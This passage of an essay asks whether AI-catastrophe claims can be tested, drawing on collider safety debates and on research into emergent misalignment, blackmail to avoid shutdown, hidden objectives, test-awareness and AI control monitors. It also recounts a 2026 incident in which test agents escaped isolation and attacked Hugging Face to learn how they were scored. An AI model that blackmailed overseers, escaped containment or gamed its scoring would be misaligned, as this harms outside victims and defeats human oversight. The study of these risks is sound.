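Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by considering objects whose destruction would have left people alive. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are over ten billion years old. But neither fact is evidence against vacuum decay, which would arrive at the speed of light and so give no warning.

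For vacuum decay, they used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay destroyed regions of space at a constant rate, fewer regions would last long enough to form planets late, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. For example, if a region lasted a billion years on average, it would be e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to survive for four billion years as for nine. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven safety report, nature triggers dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, so they calculated an upper limit of 10⁻¹² a year for the risk from accelerators.

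Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) pointed out that the Earth's formation date provides no information about most disasters. An asteroid or a passing black hole can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet, so late planets would be as likely as early ones to have observers on them. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent also objected that on cautious assumptions the Brookhaven factor is ten rather than a thousand, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰.

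In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied similar reasoning to natural disasters such as giant volcanic eruptions. The anthropic shadow is their term for the disasters that nobody could find in their own past. Suppose a planet has a 50% chance of such an eruption every million years, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have no eruption and keep their inhabitants, while only 50 of the other 500 do. An eruption therefore appears in the past of 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high. Survivors' records would never include a disaster that nobody can survive, and Ćirković and his colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on such records.

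Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it omits half the evidence. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet find one eruption in eleven periods of a million years each. Each eruption again had a 90% chance of killing them. They want to compare the hypothesis that the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 11.

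| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| They survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower chance |
| They find one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher chance |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower chance |

Ćirković and colleagues concentrated on the evidence in the second row, which suggests that eruptions are more common than the record implies. But the first row is much stronger evidence in the other direction. Someone who tossed a coin eleven times and saw one head would get the same combined ratio, 72 to 1, when comparing a 1 in 11 chance of heads with a 1 in 2 chance. The deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect the ratio, because once the inhabitants know how many eruptions there were, their chance of surviving them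 is the same under both hypotheses.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen everyone on Earth die, so she can clearly learn from their survival. A person on Earth has the same facts about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is on Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change his estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

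Thomas's reply depends on a disputed assumption about what people should believe before they know who they are, or even that they exist. On some views, a hypothesis's probability depends partly on how many observers it predicts. Thomas thinks people shouldn't have to wait for philosophers to settle this before reasoning about chances in the ordinary way. He is probably right, since otherwise the same puzzle would arise for any coin toss that could change how many people are born.

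If Thomas is right, people can treat the years that RHIC and the LHC have run without incident as ordinary evidence of safety. But those years don't rule out a slow disaster. Dar and his colleagues also calculated a limit for a disaster that might take up to a billion years to destroy the Earth, and this limit was a hundred times weaker than their limit for a quick one. If the disaster were slow, people could survive the decisive test without learning its result.

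### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Michelangelo Mangano once spoke at Oxford of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC's black holes would cause a disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That number can be the result of a calculation but not the whole risk, because the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is much larger. Kent's earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, makes the same point about probabilities of error as low as one in a million, which would be tiny in normal science but "alarmingly high" when the Earth is at stake.

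Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, and that one such argument in a thousand is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so suppose that even then the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The total is

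10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A report that gave a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ would lead to almost the same total.

A rate of one flawed argument in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Dar's argument about strangelets needed around thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

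Nuclear weapons designers made a serious mistake of this kind in 1954. They expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It produced 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers worked at Los Alamos, where physicists had also studied whether a bomb could ignite the air. They understood the basic theory and knew that lives were at stake, but they still left an important reaction out of their model.

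Ord and colleagues give another example, saying that RHIC ran for five years on a flawed safety argument before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the selection effect. If Thomas is right, the Earth's survival was good evidence all along and the argument did not have that flaw. But then Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was wrong, and several careful people accepted it. Either way, some experts were wrong about how to assess a risk to the whole planet.

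The weak point of the formula is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, because nobody knows how to estimate it. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second half of the formula would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(*X* | not *A*) must be below 0.15%. A physicist might well find even 0.15% absurdly high, since a mistake about white dwarfs doesn't make dangerous black holes any easier to produce. Ord and colleagues reply that the physicist should give an argument for a lower figure rather than assume one.

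Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that an act as ordinary as dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They point out that no known mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it. But physicists had described specific ways in which colliders might cause a disaster.

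More arguments can reduce the risk of error. Giddings and Mangano gave three: that black holes evaporate, that any that don't should keep their charge and so stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and that the existence of old white dwarfs rules out the remaining dangerous cases. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The true chance is higher because the first two rely on similar quantum principles, so they aren't fully independent. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and checking whether the theory correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

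The formula also lowers very confident predictions of catastrophe. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99.9% chance that an experiment will kill everyone. If the argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 20%, the total is

0.999 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.92.

The chance of survival rises from one in a thousand to about one in twelve.

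## What can be tested about catastrophic AI before it exists

Giddings and Mangano could use old white dwarfs to check the collider's safety because they could work out what dangerous black holes would have done to such stars. Nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence, but researchers can study the weaker AI systems that exist and identify which steps in the argument for disaster those systems provide evidence about.

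The hypothesis needs five links to hold:

| Link | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people | Measured ability levels off for years despite heavy spending, or governments enforce a ban |
| Its goals differ from what its makers intended | What developers reward in training reliably predicts how a system acts in unfamiliar situations, and goes on doing so as systems improve |
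| It pursues those goals against resistance | Systems accept correction and shutdown even when they could avoid it and would gain by doing so |
| Safeguards fail | Monitors and barriers keep stopping systems that researchers have deliberately set up to evade them |
| The result is global | Failures stay local and people recover from them, even as systems become more capable |

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider an argument with just two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They identify four main ways humanity might survive. The science needed to build such systems may prove too hard, or people may ban the research. If such systems are built, their goals may give them no reason to destroy us, or people may reliably detect and disable the ones that have such a reason.

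These four ways out match the links about capability, goals and safeguards fairly well. None matches the link about scale, because Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" as able to threaten humanity's survival. A critic who accepts that AI will escape control but expects the damage to stay local would therefore have to reject their first premise, even though the disagreement isn't really about how capable AI will be. The capability link could also fail because governments decide to stop AI development, which no experiment on AI can reveal.

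To estimate the risk, they multiply the chances that each way out fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of success gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Someone who gives each 10% gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and someone who gives each 90% gets one in ten thousand. (They count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, and look ahead a few thousand years, so these figures aren't comparable with forecasts of extinction this century.)

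They conclude that an optimist must be very sure of these survival stories to dismiss the risk. That follows, but the conclusion depends heavily on the 50% figures, which need evidence behind them. Anyone who divided the same four stories into eight and again gave each 50% would get a risk of 0.4% without having learned anything about AI.

### Growing capability

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes on half its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the horizon doubled about every five months. In March 2026 METR corrected its method and cut recent values by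 up to 20%, which hardly changes the rate. By May it could only report that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

The capability link could have failed this test. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that progress was about to stall was wrong. But the tasks have clear right answers, the systems fail half of them at the stated length, and being able to do a long day's programming is far short of being much better than people at nearly everything.

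Cappelen and colleagues report two reasons to expect a plateau in AI progress. Developers may run out of human writing to train on, and enlarging language models may never produce the ability to plan. They reply that such obstacles might delay progress for decades but probably not for millennia. They also doubt that disaster requires superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons might be enough. If so, evidence that superintelligence is impossible wouldn't refute this link in the argument.

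### Goals nobody intended

Engineers knew long before chatbots that a program may learn something other than what they wanted. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for moving towards the target but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles, collecting the reward. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues cites this to argue that Yudkowsky deserves no credit for predicting such failures. By Lakatos's standard the commenter is right, because a prediction isn't new if the field already knows it. But the bicycle is still evidence that such failures can happen, regardless of who predicted them first.

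Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and doesn't mention them. When they then asked the model a selection of open questions unrelated to code, it gave a harmful or hostile answer about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it. The effect apparently depended on the assistant deceiving the user.

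Nobody had trained the model to talk about enslaving people, and the result surprised the researchers. This suggests that developers don't yet know what a given kind of training will produce. However, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Because the fault is easy to cause by accident but also easy to repair once somebody notices it, it supports the link about goals more than the link about safeguards.

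Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested goals and resistance together in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave sixteen models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one version, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's task and the firm's plans, the harmful behaviour went away.

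The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in ordinary use. They found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% where it wrote that it was probably a test. That could mean tests understate the danger. But nobody assigned the two beliefs at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways.

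Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported remarkable conversations, until Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts. In Summerfield's view, researchers who study AI scheming make similar mistakes. They rely on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe outputs in words like "wants" and "pretends" that assume the conclusion.

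The criticism applies to some studies more than others. Betley's team had several control conditions and questions it had fixed beforehand, and Lynch's had at least one good control. But Lynch's blackmail study placed an email about an affair next to one about a shutdown, which is a strong prompt. The study shows that models can behave this way when a situation invites it, but provides little evidence of how often real situations do.

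A commenter on the forum copy of the essay complains that sceptics ask for demonstrations and then dismiss them as toy examples, when they were only meant to show that a behaviour is plausible. That is a fair defence of the experiments, as long as nobody cites them as evidence that the behaviour is likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite such cases as support for a stronger claim, that present methods produce systems with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all human behaviours, so the evidence fits "human drives" better. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, counters that several chatbots have shown an odd fascination with spirals, and adds that human drives would be little comfort, since ordinary people have supported genocide. Barnett and colleagues seem to be right about which drives the evidence favours. But the link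 requires only that the goals differ from what the makers intended, and no company intended to build a system that blackmails people, so the same evidence can support this link even if it counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation.

They base the explanation on evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and people ended up liking ice cream, which nobody could have foreseen. Barnett and colleagues object that selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison, since people raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. One commenter on the forum replies that developers can in principle adjust every connection, but in practice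 they choose a simple measure of success and leave the adjustments to gradient descent, so their control is much cruder than it sounds.

Neither analogy can settle this, but researchers can test it by training models towards a stated aim, putting them in situations unlike any in training, and measuring how often the aim predicts what they do. Betley's experiment is one such measurement, and its result was bad, though every new product that behaves well is a rough measurement with a good result.

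### What good behaviour is worth

Barnett and colleagues emphasize that millions of people use AI every day in situations its developers never anticipated, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly answers reveal little about the chatbots' goals. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would justify any suspicion. Biscuits that a coworker brings to the office might be poisoned, they argue, but nobody should believe they are without specific evidence of a plot.

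We can trust biscuits that a colleague brings to work because people have brought food to work for generations and hardly any of them poisoned it, although most could have. AI models have not had a comparable opportunity to do harm. S.K. points out that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. We should therefore expect today's models to behave well whether or not their goals are safe.

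Still, if bad behaviour counts as evidence, good behaviour must count too. Suppose the chance of seeing flagrant misconduct in a new model is 20% if present methods tend to produce dangerous goals and 5% if they don't. Misconduct then favours the pessimists by four to one, and its absence favours the optimists by 0.95 to 0.8, or about 1.2 to one. That is weak evidence, but it adds up over many models if the results are independent. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give good behaviour less weight than bad, but not zero weight if they count cases of blackmail as evidence.

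### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

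This was a natural experiment, more realistic than a test with an invented inbox because the victim was real and nobody had scripted the events. It bears most directly on safeguards. The isolation failed, and the oversight also failed for a while. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

The incident is also evidence about goals, though fairly weak evidence. OpenAI had set the agents to hack, so only their choice of target was surprising. An attack on the scoring system looks more like the bicycle going round in circles than like a plan to rule the world. The evidence about resistance is weaker still. The agents got past a barrier, but this doesn't show what they would do if people were trying to switch them off, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it understood what had happened. The attack was also limited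 in scale, hitting one company. About 500 agents didn't take part, and it would be useful to know why.

The danger in the incident came from hundreds of systems working together, which is the kind of danger Cappelen and colleagues worry about when they point to sheer numbers. This bears on the capability link, but time horizons don't capture it because METR's tasks measure what a system can do alone.

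Researchers usually can't repeat a natural experiment, such as an asteroid impact, with one condition changed. This one is at least a partial exception, because OpenAI can run similar agents in a simulated network, remove the message board or the reward for a high score, and see whether the attack still happens.

Researchers can also test safeguards without waiting for a system to misbehave. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues told GPT-4 to hide flaws in the code it wrote, and in *AI Control* (2023) they measured how often a weaker model and a little human checking caught them. The limitation is arithmetical. If a safeguard works in *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

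3 / *n*.

A safeguard that works in a thousand trials could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks accumulate, since safeguards would have to work for thousands of years against systems that keep improving. Even a constant risk of 0.1% a year gives about a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand years. It would take about three million trials without a failure to show that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts, and each new generation of AI might make the old trials irrelevant.

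### Before and after

Everything so far concerns systems that can't kill everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the central difficulty. They distinguish between *before*, when an AI is too weak to destroy humanity or to stop people from changing its goals, and *after*, when it could do both and so must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before, but the ideas have to work after, on the first attempt.

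Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. The three founded Mechanize, which sells AI companies simulated workplaces for training their models and aims to automate all work. They therefore have a financial interest in the answer, and they acknowledge at the start of their essay that critics think their work will destroy the world, but neither fact makes their argument wrong.

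Barnett and colleagues say that most technologies develop step by step, and that a wide range lies between a helpless system and one that could conquer the world. Microsoft, for example, couldn't easily be shut down, but it also couldn't wipe out humanity. They say AI will pass through the same range, and people will see problems and fix them along the way. Similarly, if genetic engineers made each generation of humans a little cleverer, they would have many chances to notice trouble before anyone became unstoppable. According to Barnett and colleagues, OpenAI's language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it, without the help of a grand theory.

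Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy that if you enslave dragons, it hardly matters how slowly they grow, because they will roast you once they are big enough. Barnett and colleagues reply, correctly, that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. But the argument doesn't depend on the analogy. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a gap between situations where people can learn from their failures and situations where "failure kills the observer". Lessons from the first must still hold in the second, even if the change from one to the other is gradual.

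AI may become dangerous gradually and still cause a catastrophe suddenly, just as ice may thin gradually towards the middle of a lake and still give way all at once. Gradual development helps with testing only if it produces warning signs before the catastrophe, like ice that creaks before it breaks.

The two sides' claims are partly compatible. Capability may grow smoothly, as Barnett and colleagues show, and some failure might still be final, as Yudkowsky and Soares show. Even then, earlier failures could give warning. The dispute depends mainly on whether failures before the gap resemble failures after it. Koçak and colleagues found that the same question divides LeCun and Yampolskiy, who disagree about whether a history of successful countermeasures is any guide to a failure nobody can undo.

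The pessimists have the stronger case about a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, because it would give no warning. Clumsier failures, such as cheating on a task or breaking out to look at a scoring system, favor the optimists, since people have caught many of them.

The Hugging Face incident happened eight months after Barnett and colleagues wrote, and it fits both accounts. They can say it was the sort of intermediate problem they expected, which people noticed and could learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the same lapse with a stronger system would have left nobody alive to learn from it. The incident weakens the case for relying on isolation, but it hardly helps to choose between the two accounts.

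### Is the theory silent about earlier systems?

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory with some support, not for a hostile superintelligence. They say that if Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts nothing about earlier systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". But in an appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by existing models and say that these look just like what their theory predicts, while the view that it's easy to make AI nice predicts otherwise. A theory that passes or fails on such evidence does predict something about earlier systems. Barnett and colleagues also make a better complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares made the list after the fact. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would make them friendly, and then argued that their theory had fitted all along.

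*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that the arguments for disaster are unfalsifiable in practice but says they may still be right. It puts the risk at about 10% and asks safety researchers for claims that could raise or lower that estimate. A commenter on the forum copy of the Mechanize essay goes further, calling it silly to answer a logical argument about the future by pointing to a lack of data. But the argument isn't a proof, because it depends on premises about how training works and what future machines will do, which logic can't establish.

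The kind of claim the post's author wants isn't hard to design. Engineers test whether small blocks of concrete predict the strength of larger ones, and AI researchers could test a similar extrapolation across generations of models. They would apply the safety methods that worked on one generation, unchanged, to the next, and write down beforehand how many failures they expect. Forecasts that kept coming true would support Barnett and colleagues, while failures that nobody had forecast at each jump in ability would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Both sides could agree to this test without conceding anything. It would show whether the smaller jumps are getting easier or harder to predict, though it still wouldn't cover the jump to the first system able to win.

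### When the test itself is the problem

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that this sort of evidence will be unavailable when people need it most. Their article, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, concerns systems that plan far ahead to get as much reward as possible. Such a system might get more by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and keeping people from interfering. Testing whether it would do so is dangerous if the test gives it a real chance to take control. If the test doesn't, a capable system may recognise this and behave well, so developers wouldn't learn what it would do with a real chance.

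Both halves of this dilemma already have mild examples. A test of hacking ability harmed an outside company in July 2026, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it wrote that it was in a test. But in both cases, people found out what had happened. The dilemma Cohen and colleagues describe holds fully only for a system that can reliably tell tests from reality and hide its reasoning, and their argument doesn't show when such a system will arrive.

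One possible way out is to examine the inside of the system rather than its behavior. Cappelen and colleagues mention lie detectors for AI, which look for cases where a model's internal representation of what is true differs from what it writes. Weber's question about severe tests applies here: how would anyone know that the detector works? One way to find out is to plant a problem and see whether it is detected. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did something like this for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in how other models score answers, and to conceal this. They then gave it to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden aim. The fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or its training data, did not.

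This was a good partial test of a method that people might rely on later. But humans had planted the hidden aim, and the method may miss one that arises by itself. The model was also much less capable than the ones that worry Cohen.

### Could theory do the job instead?

The physicists at Los Alamos could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, without having to test it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether anyone could do the same for AI. They start from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their extreme version says that virtually any goal, if pursued to the limit, would lead to human extinction. They leave open whether this is true and ask what a mathematical model would have to contain to help anyone decide.

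In their example, Alice has pointed a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still is no use for evaluating Bob's argument, however accurately it describes the engine. A model used to evaluate an argument must include whatever the argument depends on, even if it gets a lot else wrong.

The argument about AI runs as follows. People can't specify exactly what they value. A system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take the world apart for resources, and people depend on that world to live. Restrictions won't hold a powerful enough system, because it can find ways round them. From this, Kovarik and colleagues derive what a useful model needs:

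- Things that people care about, such as happiness or harm, must not be basic ingredients. A game with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying them.
- The system must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, a program famously went in circles to collect points, but the worst it could do was crash a boat.
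- There must be at least one way round restrictions. The system might influence other agents, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions, or use some feature of the world that its designers didn't know about.

The modeller must also have tried to represent reality with some accuracy. A proof requires a model simple enough for experts to find the best strategy for each goal and show that it is the best.

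These demands conflict. The real world meets all of them except the last, while simple games and some forms of poker meet the last but fail most of the others. Each added feature makes the mathematics harder, so a model rich enough to be informative may be too complicated to solve. Experiments would avoid the mathematics, but Kovarik and colleagues point out that they may require ever more powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one. The researchers therefore fear that the danger, if it is real, could be undetectable by present scientific methods.

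That worry is more careful than Andreessen's, and it leads to a different conclusion. If we would see no sign of a danger even if it existed, then seeing none is no reason to feel safe.

It may also be too pessimistic. Scientists have learned a great deal about nuclear winter without a complete proof. Kovarik and colleagues themselves say that researchers could still use a model nobody can solve for experiments, and might split the question into parts simple enough to study separately. Their hypothesis concerns the limit of unbounded power, so even a proof wouldn't show how much power is too much, or whether anyone will build a machine that has it. The evidence on unintended goals and failing safeguards, though untidy, concerns existing machines.

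### The strong claim and a modest one

How far all this meets the demarcation criteria depends on the claim being tested. The strong claim is that any superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone. A modest claim might be that as companies build more capable agents by present methods, some agents will keep getting past the companies' safeguards, and the worst damage they do will grow.

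Both the strong claim and the modest one meet Popper's logical criterion. People could refute the strong claim, but only by running the decisive test and surviving it. The modest claim would be refuted if, over a few years, agents became much more capable and the worst incidents became smaller, provided its supporters had said how they would measure damage. Popper's rule of method is harder for Yudkowsky and Soares to satisfy. They would have to name results from the next few generations of AI that would lower their confidence, and then accept those results if they came.

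By Lakatos's criterion, the strong claim has a poor record if Barnett and colleagues describe it fairly, because its defenders explained friendly chatbots only after the chatbots had appeared. The events of July 2026 would support the modest claim. Oddly, they would also support a remark in the Mechanize essay, where Barnett and colleagues wrote that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems. Their example was reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score it. An attack on Hugging Face to learn about a scoring system comes close to that, although it did more harm than "reward hacking" usually suggests.

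Laudan would skip all this and ask how well founded each claim is. The modest claim has direct evidence for most of what it says, though from only a few years and a handful of serious incidents. For the strong claim, the evidence thins out along the chain. Suppose someone is persuaded by the research so far and gives 90% each to the links about capability, goals and failing safeguards. The other two are that a system able to win would fight to keep its goals, and that the result would be global. Nobody has tested either of these anywhere near the danger. If that person gives each of them 50%, the total is

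0.9³ × 0.5² ≈ 0.18.

At 95% for each of the two links, the total is about 66%, and at 10% each it is under 1%. Yet these three people could agree on every experiment run so far. Even the most worried of them would need to be nearly certain of all five links to conclude that "everyone dies", and by Hansson's standard it would be a mistake to announce that conclusion as established knowledge. It would also be a mistake for the person at 10% to announce the opposite conclusion as established, because that person has no better evidence about those two links than the others.

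## Acting on hypotheses that cannot be fully tested

People who agree about every AI experiment so far may still disagree about whether anyone should build a superintelligence, and somebody has to decide. According to step 6 of the argument, whoever decides may ignore the disaster hypothesis because it is unscientific. Laudan denied that this label matters, but even if it does, step 6 still assumes that people don't need an answer to a question that science can't answer.

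Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had met many questions of fact that science can't answer. In *Science and Trans-Science*, Weinberg (1972) called these questions trans-scientific.

One of his examples is the effect of very low doses of radiation. In mice, 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, which was close to the yearly dose that regulators then accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting that increase with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice. The number needed grows with the square of the reduction in dose, so a dose about thirty times higher would need only about 10 million.

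Other experiments, which were only partial tests, gave indirect evidence that low doses do less harm than they would if harm were proportional to dose. Weinberg called these results suggestive but not definitive because they still relied on extrapolation from higher doses.

Weinberg also discussed rare reactor accidents. Engineers draw a tree of everything that might go wrong, look up how often each valve or switch fails, and calculate the chance of a catastrophe, perhaps one in 10 million per reactor per year. He distrusted such figures because nobody can prove that the tree includes every possible failure. Nobody can check the result directly either, since 1,000 reactors would have to run for 10,000 years to produce one such accident on average.

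Experts agreed that if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless something else prevented it. They disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once, and no experiment could settle the question.

Weinberg wanted scientists to say honestly where their knowledge ended, and the public and its representatives to decide from there, helped by hearings where opposing experts could question each other. He did not conclude that anyone could ignore the rods. A regulator has to license the reactor or refuse, whether or not scientists can estimate how likely the rods are to fail, so Step 6 fails as a general rule.

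*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal *Minerva* in reply to the essay, distinguished questions that science can't answer yet from those it can never answer. A government can pay for research on the first kind, but it has to plan without answers to the second. Researchers can probably find out in time whether today's safeguards will hold against the next generation of AI. But until a system able to defeat humanity exists, there may be no answer to whether the first one would try to do so.

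### What a clean record can show

Supporters of a new technology often point out that nothing terrible has happened so far. How much this proves depends on the number of trials, and the limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate of an AI safeguard applies to any clean record. To derive it, suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

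(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons for complications those surgeons had not yet seen.

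The rule does not account for what people knew before the trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines this issue. Engineers can open a new bridge without first driving 30,000 lorries over it because they already know a great deal about steel. Such knowledge can replace many trials, but only if it applies to the new case.

Software that keeps aircraft in the air has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

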